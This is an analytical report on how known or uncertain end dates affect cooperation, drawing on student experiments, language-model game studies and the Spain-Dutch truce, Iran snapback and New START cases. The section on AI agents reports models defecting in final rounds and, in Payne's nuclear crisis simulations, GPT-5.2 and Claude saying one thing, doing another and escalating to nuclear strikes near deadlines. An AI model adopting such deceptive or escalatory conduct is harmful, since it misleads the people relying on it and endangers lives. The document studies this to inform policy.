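Neyman proved that cooperation can become possible when the last round is not common knowledge. Experimenters have tried a version in which two players receive different signals about the length of their game. One signal is the true number of rounds, and the other is five rounds too low. A player who sees 15 therefore knows that the game will last either 15 or 20 rounds. Both players know the game is finite, and each knows that the other knows, but the exact end is not common knowledge. In theory, the pair may defect throughout or cooperate until the second-last round.

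Many players kept cooperating after the round given by their own signal. By then, they could work out that five rounds remained. Their partners had seen the higher number and had to allow for another five rounds after that, so cooperation could still be worthwhile, as in Salmi's partnership game.

This result supports the idea that private uncertainty about the end can protect cooperation. But the experimenters controlled what each player knew, and the players could not compare signals. Governments would have spies, and their officials might leak information. Governments would also have reason to lie, since one that planned to leave the agreement soon would gain by persuading the others that it would stay.

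### Guessing the last round

When a game ends at random, with the same chance of continuing after every round, a player who finds it worthwhile to cooperate in the first round should go on cooperating. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) tested this with 100 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each student played 24 games against a computer program, with continuation probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. The students knew that the program would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. Cooperation was the better choice when the continuation probability was above 0.5.

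The design removes two common reasons for departing from the theory, because students did not have to guess what their opponent would do and were unlikely to feel generous towards a program. Their cooperation depended strongly on the probability of another round. They cooperated in the first round 9.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.1 and 76 per cent when it was 0.7. Estimates from ordinary experiments imply a range of only about 46 to 56 per cent for beginners who face other people. Much of the failure to cooperate in those experiments may therefore come from doubt about the other player, which inspection and reliable communication could reduce.

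Cooperation also fell as a game went on. After allowing for earlier defections and for the continuation probability, Duffy and colleagues estimate that students were 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round three than in round one, and 19 points less likely in round four. They suggest that some students were "sniping", or defecting in the round they guessed would be the last, when no one could retaliate.

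Sniping is a plausible explanation, but nobody asked the students for their reasons. Some clearly made mistakes. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, when nothing could make the program cooperate again. Mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the decline, because it was steeper among students who did well on a test of careful reasoning. These students were 29 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round four than in round one, while the decline among the others was not statistically significant.

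Sniping also didn't earn many extra points. A student who foresaw the end of every game could have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 for a student who followed the optimal policy. The actual average was 3,835. When the probability of continuing is constant, guessing when a game will end is a form of the gambler's fallacy, because a game that has lasted four rounds is no more likely to end after the next round than a new one.

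If students try to defect just before the end when they have no useful information about its timing, governments with good information could be expected to try as well. An open-ended pause would give governments better clues than the students had, such as converging opinion or a powerful government publicly losing patience. Choosing the end date by public lottery would remove these clues, but parties might still defect on hunches.

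Players in all of these games also learn of every defection immediately. Dal Bó mentions an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players saw only a noisy public signal of what had happened, and cooperation fell as the noise increased. This result is more relevant to secret preparation, where the others may see only a suspicious factory or an unexplained purchase.

### When one player is about to grow stronger

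The players in these prisoner's dilemmas stay equally strong throughout. Tingley instead tested the shifting-power problem by having students divide a dollar in each round while the balance of power changed between the first round and the second. Each of the two treatments had 36 students, in three sessions of 12. Each student played the other 11 in the session once, then played them all again.

In each round, the rising player offered the declining player a share of the dollar. If the declining player accepted, they split the dollar that way, and the game might continue. If the declining player refused, each paid 20 cents, and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in later rounds. The continuation probability was 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other. The students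 knew all these figures.

With the lower continuation probability, Fearon's model predicts peace. The rising player should offer 73 cents in the first round, and the declining player should accept. With the higher probability, no offer is large enough to keep the peace. The declining player can expect about $2.13 from the lottery but at most $1.56 from peace, even if the rising player offers the whole first dollar.

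The table shows how often declining players rejected the first offer.

| Offers counted | Time through | Continuation probability 0.3 | Continuation probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers | First | 55% | 54% |
| All offers | Second | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | First | 38% | 48% |
| At least 50 cents | Second | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | First | 24% | 43% |
| At least 70 cents | Second | 35% | 61% |

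The first time through, the continuation probability made no difference to the overall rate of conflict. The second time, a longer future went with more conflict, as the model predicts. The evidence for this is weak across all offers (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), stronger for offers of at least 50 cents (p < 0.05), and strongest for offers of at least 70 cents (p < 0.01). The comparison of all offers probably understates the effect, because rising players made higher offers in the treatment with the longer future. Comparing offers of similar size removes most of this difference in offers.

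The model predicts rejection rates of zero and 100 per cent in the two treatments, but the observed rates were 51 and 63 per cent. Much of the unexpected conflict under the lower probability came from low offers. The average first offer was 56 cents the first time through and 63 cents the second. A declining player who accepted 63 cents, and then received the small shares that the model predicts for later rounds, would get a total of about 70 cents. The lottery was worth 80 cents, so a player who cared only about money would do better to reject the offer.

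Declining players turned down 35 per cent of offers of 70 cents or more, which low offers do not explain, although an offer of exactly 70 cents was still slightly too low. Some players may have enjoyed the gamble or resented what was coming. In the other treatment, more than a third accepted an offer that they should have refused according to the model. They may have disliked the risk of the lottery or hoped that the rising player would be generous later.

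The low offers are worrying for a long reflection. In the first treatment, a peaceful bargain existed and both players knew every number needed to find it, but about half of the pairs still fought. The bargains described in the previous sections often leave a narrow range of acceptable terms, and real governments would have to find that range without agreed figures for anyone's power or for the losses from a breach.

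Conflict also destroyed a larger share of the total at stake when the game was likely to be short, because each player paid 20 cents in both treatments. A fixed loss exaggerates the effect of a long future, as noted earlier, but this does not undermine the prediction here. If fighting instead destroyed a fixed fraction of the total, and the rising player still made every offer, the model would still predict peace at a continuation probability of 0.3. It would also predict conflict at 0.7, unless that fraction exceeded about 39 per cent.

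According to Tingley, McBride and Skaperdas independently used a different model in 2009 and also found that a longer future led to less efficient outcomes. Because two different designs gave similar results, the finding is less likely to depend on some detail of one game. There is still little evidence compared with the many experiments on the prisoner's dilemma.

### Learning from theory instead of practice

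Tingley's result grew stronger with practice, which the parties to a long reflection would not get. They would have advisers, however, and Tingley also examined whether teaching can replace practice. Students in an undergraduate game theory course played the version with the longer future for course credit instead of money, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after it.

The students who had heard the lecture were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, though the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Rising players made higher offers after the lecture, but this difference was also only marginally significant. The students seem to have moved in the direction that the theory predicts for their own game, although the lecture had covered how repetition can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and might have led them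 to cooperate more.

If this holds more widely, a government could learn from the models that it should act before its decline, without living through several failed pauses. Tingley thinks that an experienced elite might settle into the predicted behaviour sooner than students do, since they have dealt with shifts in power before. The same knowledge might make a rising government more generous at the start, as it did for the students. In the treatment with the longer future, generosity in the first round could not have been enough, because the declining player also needed a guarantee about the later rounds.

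The higher continuation probability matches a long reflection more closely, because a declining party would have to live with its smaller share long after resumption. Tingley notes that with these figures the model predicts no conflict if the game can last at most two rounds. At a continuation probability of 0.7, the declining player in that shorter game would get 99 cents from fighting in the first round and up to $1.07 from peace. He did not test this version, so there is only theory on how people would behave in it.

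### Exit rules and power shifts in the same game

None of these experiments combines a shift in power with different exit rules or lets the players vote on when to stop, so only the models support the advantages of a veto or a fallback for a declining party. The prisoner's dilemma experiments also spread the payoffs evenly over the rounds, while a long reflection would yield little each year and an enormous prize at the end. Paying the students more would not correct this, because the temptation to defect would stay in the same proportion to the reward for cooperating.

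An experiment could come closer with modest sums. Suppose two players divide $100 at the end of a game, and one player's share falls steadily from $50 to $30 over ten rounds. Both earn 50 cents for each round they wait. Either can force an immediate division at the current shares, but both then lose $10. These are the payoffs of the hundred-year example in dollars, so the declining player should expect $35 from waiting and $40 from breaking the agreement at once.

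One group could play with a fixed end after round ten. A second could play with an end drawn at random between rounds five and fifteen, which would leave the value of waiting at $35. Players in a third group could divide the prize only when both agreed on the terms, unless one of them forced the division and accepted the loss. The declining player could then receive up to $40 of the prize, and would do better to wait if they expected more than $35.

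Such a game would still last less than an hour, and the same person would make all of a player's decisions, whereas a government in the eightieth year of a pause would be bound by promises made by people who had long since died. But the game would test how much a weak player can get for its consent, which the theory can only assume. If players in decline usually settled for $30, the veto would give them no more reason to wait than the fixed end did.

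## Simulations with AI agents

Writers usually place the long reflection after advanced AI arrives. By then AI systems might advise the parties, negotiate for them or recommend a response to a suspected breach. Researchers have begun to test how *large language models*, the systems behind today's chatbots, behave in games with a known or an uncertain end. Most of the models discussed here are versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini.

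### Cooperation in a known last round

Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations*. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round and the history so far. Affonso labelled the choices with neutral letters such as J and F so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not sway the answer.

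The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in several kinds of ten-round games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players pay into a common fund.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
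| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth and last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent typically for people. It may have reacted to the approaching end even less than the 57 per cent suggests. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. If about 59 per cent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, those same rates would produce 57 per cent cooperation in round ten. Most of its defections in the last round would then have been retaliation.

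Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns the most points, 32, compared with 30 for either cooperating throughout or defecting from round nine. Affonso likens this pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described.

These games could not show whether the last-period effect would spread to earlier rounds. Affonso tested the more expensive models, which include all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, and only once for each combination of game and program. Unlike Selten and Stoecker's students, a fixed program never learns to defect a round earlier. The models could not learn from earlier games either, because each prompt covered only the current one. Cooperation also fell sharply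 in the last round for Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model that played against other models as well as fixed programs.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, or that they may not have applied backward induction. The difference would matter to a government that relied on such a model during a pause. A model that values cooperation might keep cooperating even when told to put the country's interests first, whereas one that had failed to think ahead could start defecting once someone explained backward induction. Affonso planned to vary the goals and background stories in the prompts but did not do so on a large scale.

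### When the end is uncertain

An open-ended pause is closer to a game in which each round may be the last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave models the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs and told them the chance that the game would end after each round. Each of the three tournaments in the table below began with 24 players, two for each of 12 strategies. Two of the strategies were language models, and the others were programs such as tit-for-tat. Over five phases, high-scoring strategies gained players and low-scoring ones lost them.

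| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The continuation probability was above the one-half threshold for cooperation in the first two tournaments but below it in the third. In the third tournament, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, as the theory predicts, and the number of Gemini players grew from 2 to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and died out after two phases, so its cooperation rate of 96 per cent comes from only those two phases.

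Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and tested no probability between 25 and 75 per cent, so Gemini's cooperation might have fallen gradually or suddenly in that range. An adviser that behaved like Gemini 2.5 Flash might recommend that a party to a long reflection defect once consensus seemed close, even if nobody had set an end date. A party whose adviser behaved like GPT-4o mini would keep cooperating while others took advantage of it.

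A later experiment suggests that some models respond to the kind of ending without working out what it implies. Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a four-player, ten-round game. Each player receives 20 tokens a round and can put any number of them into a common fund. Every token contributed returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the group gains 0.6 while the contributor loses 0.6. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and then gradually give less. At all six model sizes, contributions stayed level or rose.

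The models were more cooperative when the prompt described an indefinite game with a stated chance of continuing than when it described a game of fixed length. But they did not defect in the last round, even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that the models matched the prompt to a type of game and gave a typical response to that type. If a model like this were used as an adviser, it might advise more suspicion from the first day of a pause if the pause had a fixed deadline, yet give no special warning as the deadline approached. The conclusion does not apply to every model, since Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games changed its behaviour in exactly the round where defection became safe.

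### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Payne, who ran the tournaments with Alloui-Cros, later moved from abstract games to simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In the games with deadlines, the side that held more territory on the last turn won, unless one side had already gained enough to win outright.

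On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each had a score that the models did not see, from −95 for surrender to 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory.

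The table leaves out games between two copies of the same model when counting wins.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline | Average score per action, open-ended | Average score per action, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the difference between the open-ended games and those with a deadline. With a deadline, the median of its highest score in each game rose from 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning before doing so. Its win rate rose from 0 to 75 per cent. Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent, although its behaviour hardly changed. Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and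 lost all three with a deadline.

On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover". It acknowledged that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but reasoned that it would otherwise certainly lose. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

In a 20-turn crisis over the survival of its government, GPT-5.2 was relatively restrained for 18 turns. On turn 19, it reasoned back one step from the end, arguing that this turn had to prepare for the last one, and ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. The simulation randomly made some nuclear actions more extreme, and it turned these strikes into all-out war. The same random escalation caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out attack. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and had forecast a conventional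 attack.

An adviser's or rival's conduct earlier in a pause may not predict how it will act near the end. GPT-5.2 really was restrained at first, and its opponents predicted its behavior fairly well until the last turns. But the escalation did not always come late. Six of the twelve games with deadlines ended more than two turns before the deadline.

### What else changed along with the deadline

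The two sets of games differed in their scenarios as well as their deadlines. The open-ended games used three scenarios: a test of a country's credibility with its allies and two confrontations between a rising power and a declining one. The games with deadlines used four others. In one, the briefing said that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, defeat would destroy the government, and the briefing said that "all options must be considered". Either briefing might lead a model to escalate even without a deadline.

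Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, though he thinks the deadline explains the large shifts. The contest over minerals offers some support for his view, because its briefing did not threaten anyone's survival. GPT-5.2 still reached scores of 450 and 725 in its two games there, while it never exceeded 450 without a deadline. But the contest was also unusual in that the side with more territory on the last turn would win all the deposits.

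The open-ended games also had a last turn, and the models knew it. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for all 40 turns. One side slowly lost territory, yet neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In this game at least, knowing when play would stop was not enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate. It may have needed a briefing that presented the last turn as decisive.

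Claude did escalate on turn 40 of another open-ended game. Playing the declining power against GPT-5.2, it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy the other side's cities. It gave as reasons its desperate military position and the danger of looking weak while in decline. This resembles the reasoning of a declining party, though Claude had waited until the last possible moment.

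Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. This is weak evidence on the shifting-power problem because the briefings supplied much of the argument. The rising power's briefing said that its moment had come, and the declining power's said that backing down would encourage challengers everywhere. Both sides' forces changed in size only through fighting, so a model had no objective decline to predict.

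The number of games is also very small. Even if we treat every game as independent, a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for GPT-5.2's change in win rate, and the same for Claude's. The two results also overlap, since three of GPT-5.2's six wins under a deadline were three of Claude's four losses. A clearer test would run each scenario many times with and without a deadline and change nothing else. Affonso spent $1,950 on nearly 52,000 simpler games, so repetition doesn't have to be expensive.

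In these crises, unlike in a long reflection, one side's territorial gain was also the other's loss, so there was no profitable cooperation for a deadline to undermine. The losing side in the minerals contest had a strong reason to gamble, because it would get nothing if it stayed behind. At resumption, a weaker party would have less reason to gamble if it could still expect some share, but a fallback that gave everything to the winning coalition would give the weaker party the same incentive as the losing side in the minerals contest.

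No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. This is only weak evidence that bargains in which a rising party compensates a declining one would fail, because the simulation gave models little reason to concede. Conceding usually lost ground to an opponent that escalated, and the models could not exchange territory for a binding settlement.

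### Prompts, familiar games and new versions

The same model can cooperate much more in one experiment than in another. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88 per cent of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, but 50 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 per cent of the time in the first and 29 per cent in the second. The tournament's uncertain end may explain part of the gap, but Affonso's models also faced different opponents, and his figures cover a wider range of games. Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked the models to choose C or D, the usual textbook letters, and told them to maximise their total score.

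Language models have also been trained on a great deal of writing about these games. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is a standard example, and neutral labels do little to disguise it. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory helped little in their tournaments, because the models could not look up the best move against unfamiliar opponents in a game of unknown length. However, a model needs only the general lesson that defection is advantageous when a game will probably end soon. It might not apply that lesson in a real negotiation, where nobody presents the choices as a numbered series of rounds. Payne's crises are less like textbook games, but he based the two powers loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union, and the models were probably trained on the strategic literature of that period too.

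For the same reason, the behaviour of language models is poor evidence of how governments would behave. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. These experiments can, however, help to predict the advice a government might get from a particular system.

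Even that prediction may not hold for a model's next version. In Affonso's games, the overall cooperation rate rose from 23 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.4, but fell from 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 36 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More capable models do not seem to be consistently more or less cooperative. Teo cites experiments in which models trained to reason at length contributed less to a common fund, whereas Affonso's most cooperative model was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable he tested. A government that tested its AI adviser when it signed a five-year pause would therefore need to repeat the tests on every new version, including tests of how the adviser behaves when told that the pause is about to end.

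## The record of agreements with a fixed end date

Governments have signed many agreements that end on a known date, with far higher stakes than laboratory experiments on students. Three of them show what parties do as that date approaches: the truce between Spain and the Dutch Republic from 1609 to 1621, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. For each, we can ask what was due to end, who expected to be stronger by then, what each party did beforehand, and what else might explain those actions.

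### Spain and the Dutch Republic, 1609–1621

In April 1609, after about forty years of war, Spain and the Dutch agreed to a twelve-year truce. Spain was short of money and saw the truce as temporary. It did not formally recognise Dutch independence until 1648.

The Dutch grew much stronger during the truce. *A Conflict of Empires* (Israel 1977) reports that they traded freely with Spain and Portugal, came to dominate the shipping of Baltic grain and naval stores to southern Europe, and took home a large part of the silver that left Spain. In Asia they took over much of the spice trade from the Portuguese, then under the Spanish crown, and by 1621 they handled more than twice as much pepper as the Portuguese. The money paid for the world's largest navy and for the only standing army in Europe remotely comparable to Spain's. The Spanish government saw only one solid gain for itself, the religious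 quarrels that had broken out inside the Republic.

Spanish ministers blamed the truce for all this. They may have exaggerated, since the Dutch province of Zeeland stagnated in the same years. But a government acts on its own forecast, and Madrid expected more years on the same terms to weaken Spain further.

In 1618, three years before the truce expired, four royal councils in Madrid began discussing what to do. Some officers wanted war and advised the king only to pretend to seek a new truce. Others worried about the treasury and preferred to negotiate better terms. Nearly all of them preferred war to renewing the old terms. Georges de Henin, an official who urged peace on almost any terms so that Spain could deal with its internal problems, found hardly any support.

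Spain set three conditions for renewing the truce. The Dutch had to allow Catholics to worship freely, reopen the river Scheldt so that Antwerp could trade by sea again, and withdraw from the East and West Indies. Israel argues that Madrid meant these terms to reverse the shift in power since 1609. The Dutch were never going to accept them. Holland's merchants had the most to lose from a war, but they would also have had to give up the most under a new truce, so Spain's terms drove them towards the war party.

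Spain acted much like the declining party in Fearon's account. It asked the Dutch to hand over trade and colonies, the sources of their strength, rather than to promise how they would behave once they were stronger. When the Dutch refused, Spain tried to take these by economic warfare. The marquis of Aytona told the Council of State in 1622 that without their commerce the Dutch would be "less powerful enemies" and would settle on terms that favoured Spain.

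The timing fits the theory less well. A declining party should be tempted to act before it has lost much ground, yet Spain waited for the last day. Even in 1614, when both sides sent troops into the disputed duchies of Jülich and Cleves, their armies avoided each other. The day the truce expired, Spain imposed a total embargo. All the Dutch ships at San Sebastián left port that day, and the viceroy of Valencia expelled 41 vessels within five days. But although Spain had discussed war for three years, its army in Flanders was unprepared and had no cash, so it stayed where it was for months.

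Poverty alone might explain the delay. The end date might also explain it, because by the time the councils seriously considered the question, Spain could leave lawfully in three years. In the hundred-year example, a party with a right to leave in year 25 had no reason to defect on the first day, even though it was losing ground. The truce may have lasted its full term for the same reason, and failed at renewal because the terms had become so unequal.

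The Dutch, the rising party, did more to strain the agreement while it was in force. A vague clause implied that they would keep out of Spanish America, and at first they reduced their activity in the Caribbean. From about 1615 their interest revived, and a Dutch squadron appeared off the Pacific coasts of Peru and Mexico. By 1620 Spanish officials knew that a Dutch West India Company was coming and that only force or very different terms could stop it. During a long reflection, a growing party might similarly test the vaguest parts of the restraint well before it ends.

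The war had other causes too. Prince Maurice's faction overthrew the statesman Johan van Oldenbarnevelt in 1618, which ended any remaining Dutch willingness to stay out of the Americas. In March 1621 Maurice's circle misrepresented a Spanish envoy's message as a demand for submission to the king. The Thirty Years' War had already begun in Germany. Without an expiry date, Spain and the Dutch might well have fought anyway, but the date forced both governments to choose between renewal and war in April 1621.

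Losing ground did not always make Spain want to fight. In a later study, Israel describes a proposal for an armistice of four to six years, on the sole condition that it also cover the Indies. At the time, a war in Italy was depriving Spain's Flanders army of money and supplies, and officials in Brussels and Madrid could see the balance shifting against them. A party whose weakness is temporary has a reason to buy time, whereas in 1621 Spain expected time to favour the Dutch.

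### Iran and the power to restore sanctions

In July 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany (the E3), the United States, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The restrictions were to expire in stages, and on "termination day", 18 October 2025, the UN Security Council was to stop considering the Iranian nuclear question (Security Council Report, 2025). The table gives the main dates.

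| Provision | Expiry |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on conventional arms transfers | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on ballistic missile activity | October 2023 |
| Power to restore earlier UN sanctions | October 2025 |
| Cap on the number of centrifuges enriching uranium | January 2026 |
| Limits on enrichment level and uranium stockpile | January 2031 |

The power to restore sanctions, known as *snapback*, was unusually strong. Any remaining party could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not prevent the sanctions from returning. But as Just Security points out, this power would lapse with the Council resolution that contained it. For the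 next five years, the most important limits on uranium would have stayed in force without the quickest penalty for breaking them.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, more than seven years before termination day. When President Trump announced the decision, he called the deal's sunset provisions unacceptable. He expected Iran to be free to build up its programme once the limits expired, so the United States appears to have left early because it disliked its prospects at the end. He also objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and he had campaigned against it, so we can't tell whether he would have kept an otherwise identical agreement with no expiry dates.

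Iran began to abandon its own commitments in 2019. The E3 opened the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not use snapback for another five years. Their foreign ministers listed the breaches in a letter of 8 August 2025, which appears in the UK government's *Iran nuclear* (2025). Iran had a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the permitted size. It had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, when the limit was 3.67 per cent, and over 400 kilograms of this material was unaccounted for.

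The same letter cited the expiry on 18 October. It also described the E3's July offer to support a limited extension of the relevant provisions, keeping snapback available, if Iran resumed negotiations and addressed the most urgent transparency concerns. Iran had not replied, and the ministers gave it until the end of August.

On 28 August the E3 (2025) formally invoked snapback. They still said they would use the 30 days to seek an agreement to extend the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. By the E3's account, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), the Council rejected a resolution on 19 September that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and the procedure was complete on 28 September, 20 days before the power would have lapsed.

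The extension offer is the best evidence that the approaching loss of leverage made the E3 act. The ministers offered to delay using snapback if they could keep it for longer, so their immediate concern was the expiry date. Because of the 30-day wait, they had to give notice by about 18 September to finish in time, and they gave it three weeks before that. They also had reason not to leave it to the last moment, since Russia would take over the Council's presidency in October.

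The E3 behaved much like the party in the hundred-year example that does best to wait until just before its power drops in year 80. Snapback kept its full legal force for ten years and would then have lost it all at once. The E3 could hope to bargain with it only until they used it, so using it too soon would have given up that chance.

However, Israeli and American air strikes had hit Iran's nuclear sites that June, Iran had stopped international inspections, and Iranian officials were threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any of these could have provoked a response without a deadline. But Iran had been breaking the limits for six years, and the E3 had tolerated serious breaches before. Most plausibly, Iran's conduct gave the E3 grounds to act, and they acted when they did because of the deadline.

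Snapback was a remedy within the agreement, so using it was not defection, but it still led to a dispute. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025), China, Iran and Russia referred to the E3's actions as "allegedly undertaken" in the context of the resolution. A long reflection could face the same dispute if one party used a penalty clause in the last weeks and the penalized party called it a breach.

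The case also shows why a deadline may fail to produce a deal. Iran wanted termination day to come. Just Security notes that Tehran wanted the file closed so that other states would see it as a normal member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An extension would have postponed that, so Iran had to weigh the delay against the risk that the E3 would carry out their threat. It let the offer pass and the sanctions took effect, but they brought no quick settlement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reported in November 2026 that attacks in an Iran war had repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, though a war of that size had many causes.

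If the right to penalize a cheat expired on the last day of a long reflection, every party holding that right would face the E3's choice of using it before the deadline or losing it. Some might impose a penalty on thin evidence because they could not wait for better. Penalties that remained available after resumption would remove that pressure.

### New START

New START entered into force in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its term was ten years, with one option to extend for up to five more.

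The treaty nearly expired at its first end date. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump proposed a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. President Biden took office in January 2021, and about two weeks later, just before the deadline, he and President Putin agreed to extend the treaty for the full five years. The treaty allowed no further extension, so the parties could then prolong the limits only through a new treaty or an informal understanding.

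In February 2023, three years before New START's final date, Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia stopped sending data and notifications about its forces, and the United States responded in kind, but Russia said it would respect the numerical limits. American officials later concluded that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024 but had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

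Russia's suspension of New START came too early to be much of a last-period effect, and the war in Ukraine explains it better. Putin made resumption conditional on the end of American support for Ukraine and wanted later arms talks to include Britain and France. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), the ministry also complained about how the treaty had worked in practice. Inspection and reporting broke down long before the limits did. That order would be dangerous in a long reflection, because the final years are when parties most need to know what their rivals are building.

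In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). The offer did not include verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called it a good idea but his government never formally replied. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement at the last moment, but none was in place when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

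Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary of state, objected that the old one left out tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and did nothing about the growth of China's arsenal. China, the rising party in this case, had never signed the treaty. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it has refused to join disarmament talks until the other two make large cuts. China would gain little from capping its arsenal at its present size and can expect to bargain from a stronger position later.

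An agreement between two parties can lapse because one of them fears a third. The United States had enough reason to let its agreement with Russia lapse if it believed it might need more weapons to deter Russia and a third country at once, even if it did not expect Russia to overtake it. A long reflection would have the same weakness if a state or company outside the agreement could build probes while the members held back.

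### The months after the treaty expired

The United States and Russia could both build up quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Doubling the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles would take longer. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both sides loaded everything they had, each arsenal could nearly double.

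The United States began preparing for this possibility before the treaty expired. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty, for work after 1 March 2026. The funding was lawful and public, and it set the first steps for a few weeks after the expiry. Once the treaty had expired, a spokesperson for the air force's nuclear command said the command could, if ordered, put several warheads on each land-based missile and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

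At first, neither side seems to have rushed past the limits, although the last-period effect predicts that each would do so once the limits lapsed, or even shortly before. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed that month. This does not mean that it had exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the estimate includes weapons at bomber bases and in Europe, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out tactical weapons.

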